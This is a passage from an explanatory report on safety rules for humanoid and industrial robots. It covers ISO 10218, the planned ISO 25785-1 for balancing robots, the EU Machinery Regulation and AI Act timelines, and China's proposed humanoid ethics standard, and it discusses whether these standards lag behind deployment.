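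Neither experiment involved robots, but a person supervising six robots, like the volunteers, has several things to do and long periods when nothing goes wrong. A more capable robot runs longer without help, which in theory increases the fan-out, but it also gives the supervisor less practice and more reason to look away. Frequent false alarms have a similar effect, and a supervisor who received them as often as Sun and colleagues' program produced them would probably start to ignore them.

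Fan-out measures how many robots a person can keep busy, not how many that person can keep safe. A robot that has stopped and is waiting for help mostly wastes its owner's time. But when a robot arm and a person approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres a second, three seconds of inattention is too long. A supervisor of several robots can restart them and correct their mistakes, but automatic safety functions have to prevent collisions. If a company relies on the supervisor to prevent collisions as well, the supervision is likely to be nominal.

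### The standard for industrial robots

ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its first part covers the robot, and its second covers the whole installation, including tools and guards. The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The Robot Report adds that the new edition covers cybersecurity where it affects safety, which matters if an outsider tries to take control of a robot. The new edition also includes rules for robots that share space with people. These rules used to be in a separate document.

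Some requirements have become more flexible. IBF Solutions explains that very weak robots now have their own class, for which performance level b is usually enough, on the reasoning that such robots can't do much harm. Level b allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, ten times as many as level d. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, the previous edition required two parallel channels so that one fault could not disable the protection. The new edition doesn't require this if the failure rate is low enough.

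### A planned standard for robots that balance

ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance. The proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, noted that nobody had even begun an ISO safety standard for such robots in industry, although companies were already using them.

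ISO approved the project, ISO 25785-1, in May 2025. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group, told a conference that experts could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. So they chose to cover any industrial robot that might fall over without power, however many arms, legs or wheels it has.

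ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which had reached the committee stage by June 2026, covers only workplaces that the public can't freely enter. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. It would cover a humanoid that sorts car parts by itself, but not one that dances in a shopping centre or one that staff steer around a museum. For robots outside industry, ISO refers to other standards, such as the one for service robots.

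ixbt.com's *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) reported in September on the first international test standard for walking robots, which sets out how to test them on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The tests measure how well a robot moves, so a good result does not mean that the robot is safe to stand next to.

### European law

The Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* states that there will be no period in which manufacturers can choose which of the two to follow. The regulation applies to nearly any powered machine with moving parts, whether or not it uses AI.

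Several of its requirements are difficult for humanoids. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over in use, and losing power or its network connection must not create a hazardous situation. Ding and colleagues' robot passed a small test of the network part of the second requirement. A two-legged robot would have much more trouble meeting that requirement if its battery failed while it was standing beside somebody.

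The regulation also requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk products. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this covers a policy that developers train once and then freeze. Intertek, a testing company with an interest in certification work, thinks it may. If so, a humanoid's balance policy might need outside assessment, because the robot can't stop safely without that policy. The manufacturer of an ordinary factory arm could avoid this by leaving AI out of the arm's safety functions.

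The regulation only partly covers robots used in shows. It excludes "specific equipment for use in fairgrounds or amusement parks", which might cover a robot built as a theme-park character. The exclusion is less likely to cover a general-purpose humanoid that a park has bought or rented. Exhibitors at trade fairs may display a machine that doesn't comply if they post a sign saying so, but they must still protect people during demonstrations.

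The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management and human oversight. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements because the supporting standards were late. It also moved the technical requirements for AI in machinery from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
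| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for certain uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, under the Machinery Regulation |

The last row applies only to robots with high-risk AI, such as AI that serves as a safety component. Manufacturers of these robots should no longer need separate assessments for the AI and the machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks. EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on the detailed requirements, which the European Commission still has to write.

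Much also depends on which AI counts as a safety component. Under the new regulation, AI meant only for convenience, automation or better performance does not fulfil a safety function. But the regulation's definition of a safety component also includes components whose failure endangers people. A program that sorts pictures of parts would probably be exempt, while one that moves a humanoid's legs might not be.

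### Chinese rules for humanoids

China makes most of the world's humanoids and is writing rules specifically for them. In early 2026 it presented a framework with six parts, one of them on safety and ethics, according to Kommersant's *В Китае разработали систему стандартов для человекоподобных роботов* (2026). In August the government published draft guidelines for a national system of humanoid standards, to be in place by 2028. Itacanotizie.it's *La Cina studia “100 standard” da applicare alla produzione di robot umanoidi* (2026) reports that the draft covers testing, safety and ethics, and that more than 100 humanoid standards are in development or under preliminary study in China and abroad.

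On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry asked for comments on a planned mandatory ethics standard. The standard would fill a gap in the country's binding rules for humanoids, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on, and it could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it. It would need a user's consent before any intimate physical contact. Each robot would also need a tamper-proof identifier to support the existing identity register.

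The proposal would define the responsibilities of everyone from developers to operators, which could help after an accident like the one in Xiangyang. But most of the provisions that Global Times describes concern privacy and emotional attachment, and none sets a stopping time or a distance from spectators. China will also require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December. The licences are a response to the robots' possible military use, so they will not make the robots safer for bystanders.

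### Are the rules behind?

There is good evidence that standards lag behind deployment. Chinese officials expect the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but the safety standard for balancing robots is not due until 2028, and it won't cover public places. In June 2026 the Chinese government started a programme to bring about 10,000 humanoids into regular use, two years before its own system of standards is due. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards were not keeping up with the technology. Most of the studies were about physical safety, with less attention to cybersecurity and standards.

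Europe has a similar problem with cybersecurity. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) reports that several industry groups asked the European Commission in January 2026 to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. They argued that the requirements were unclear and that the relevant standards would not arrive until late 2026, too late for manufacturers to prepare. Manufacturers have an interest in delay, but they also cannot easily design products to standards that do not exist yet.

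The opposing view is that general machine law already covers humanoids. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to stop without creating new risks, and it doesn't need to mention humanoids for this to apply to them. Ding and colleagues could build most of their safety function from certified parts and existing methods, and a company can put a humanoid behind a barrier just as it would a welding arm. Standards are voluntary, so a missing standard does not free a manufacturer from the law. But Franklin points out that customers and regulators can make a standard practically compulsory by asking for certification.

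Both views are partly right, because the law sets the goal and a standard provides an agreed way to show that a machine meets it. The existing methods are largely sufficient for a fenced humanoid. If a humanoid works among people without a barrier, a European manufacturer must ensure that it can stop safely, but there is no agreed test of whether its balance policy is reliable enough.

A barrier would have prevented the accidents in Xiangyang and Urumqi without any new standard. But if show operators are as unsure about the requirements as one Chinese park manager claimed, simple written rules, such as a minimum distance from the audience, could help long before engineers work out how to certify a humanoid's balance.
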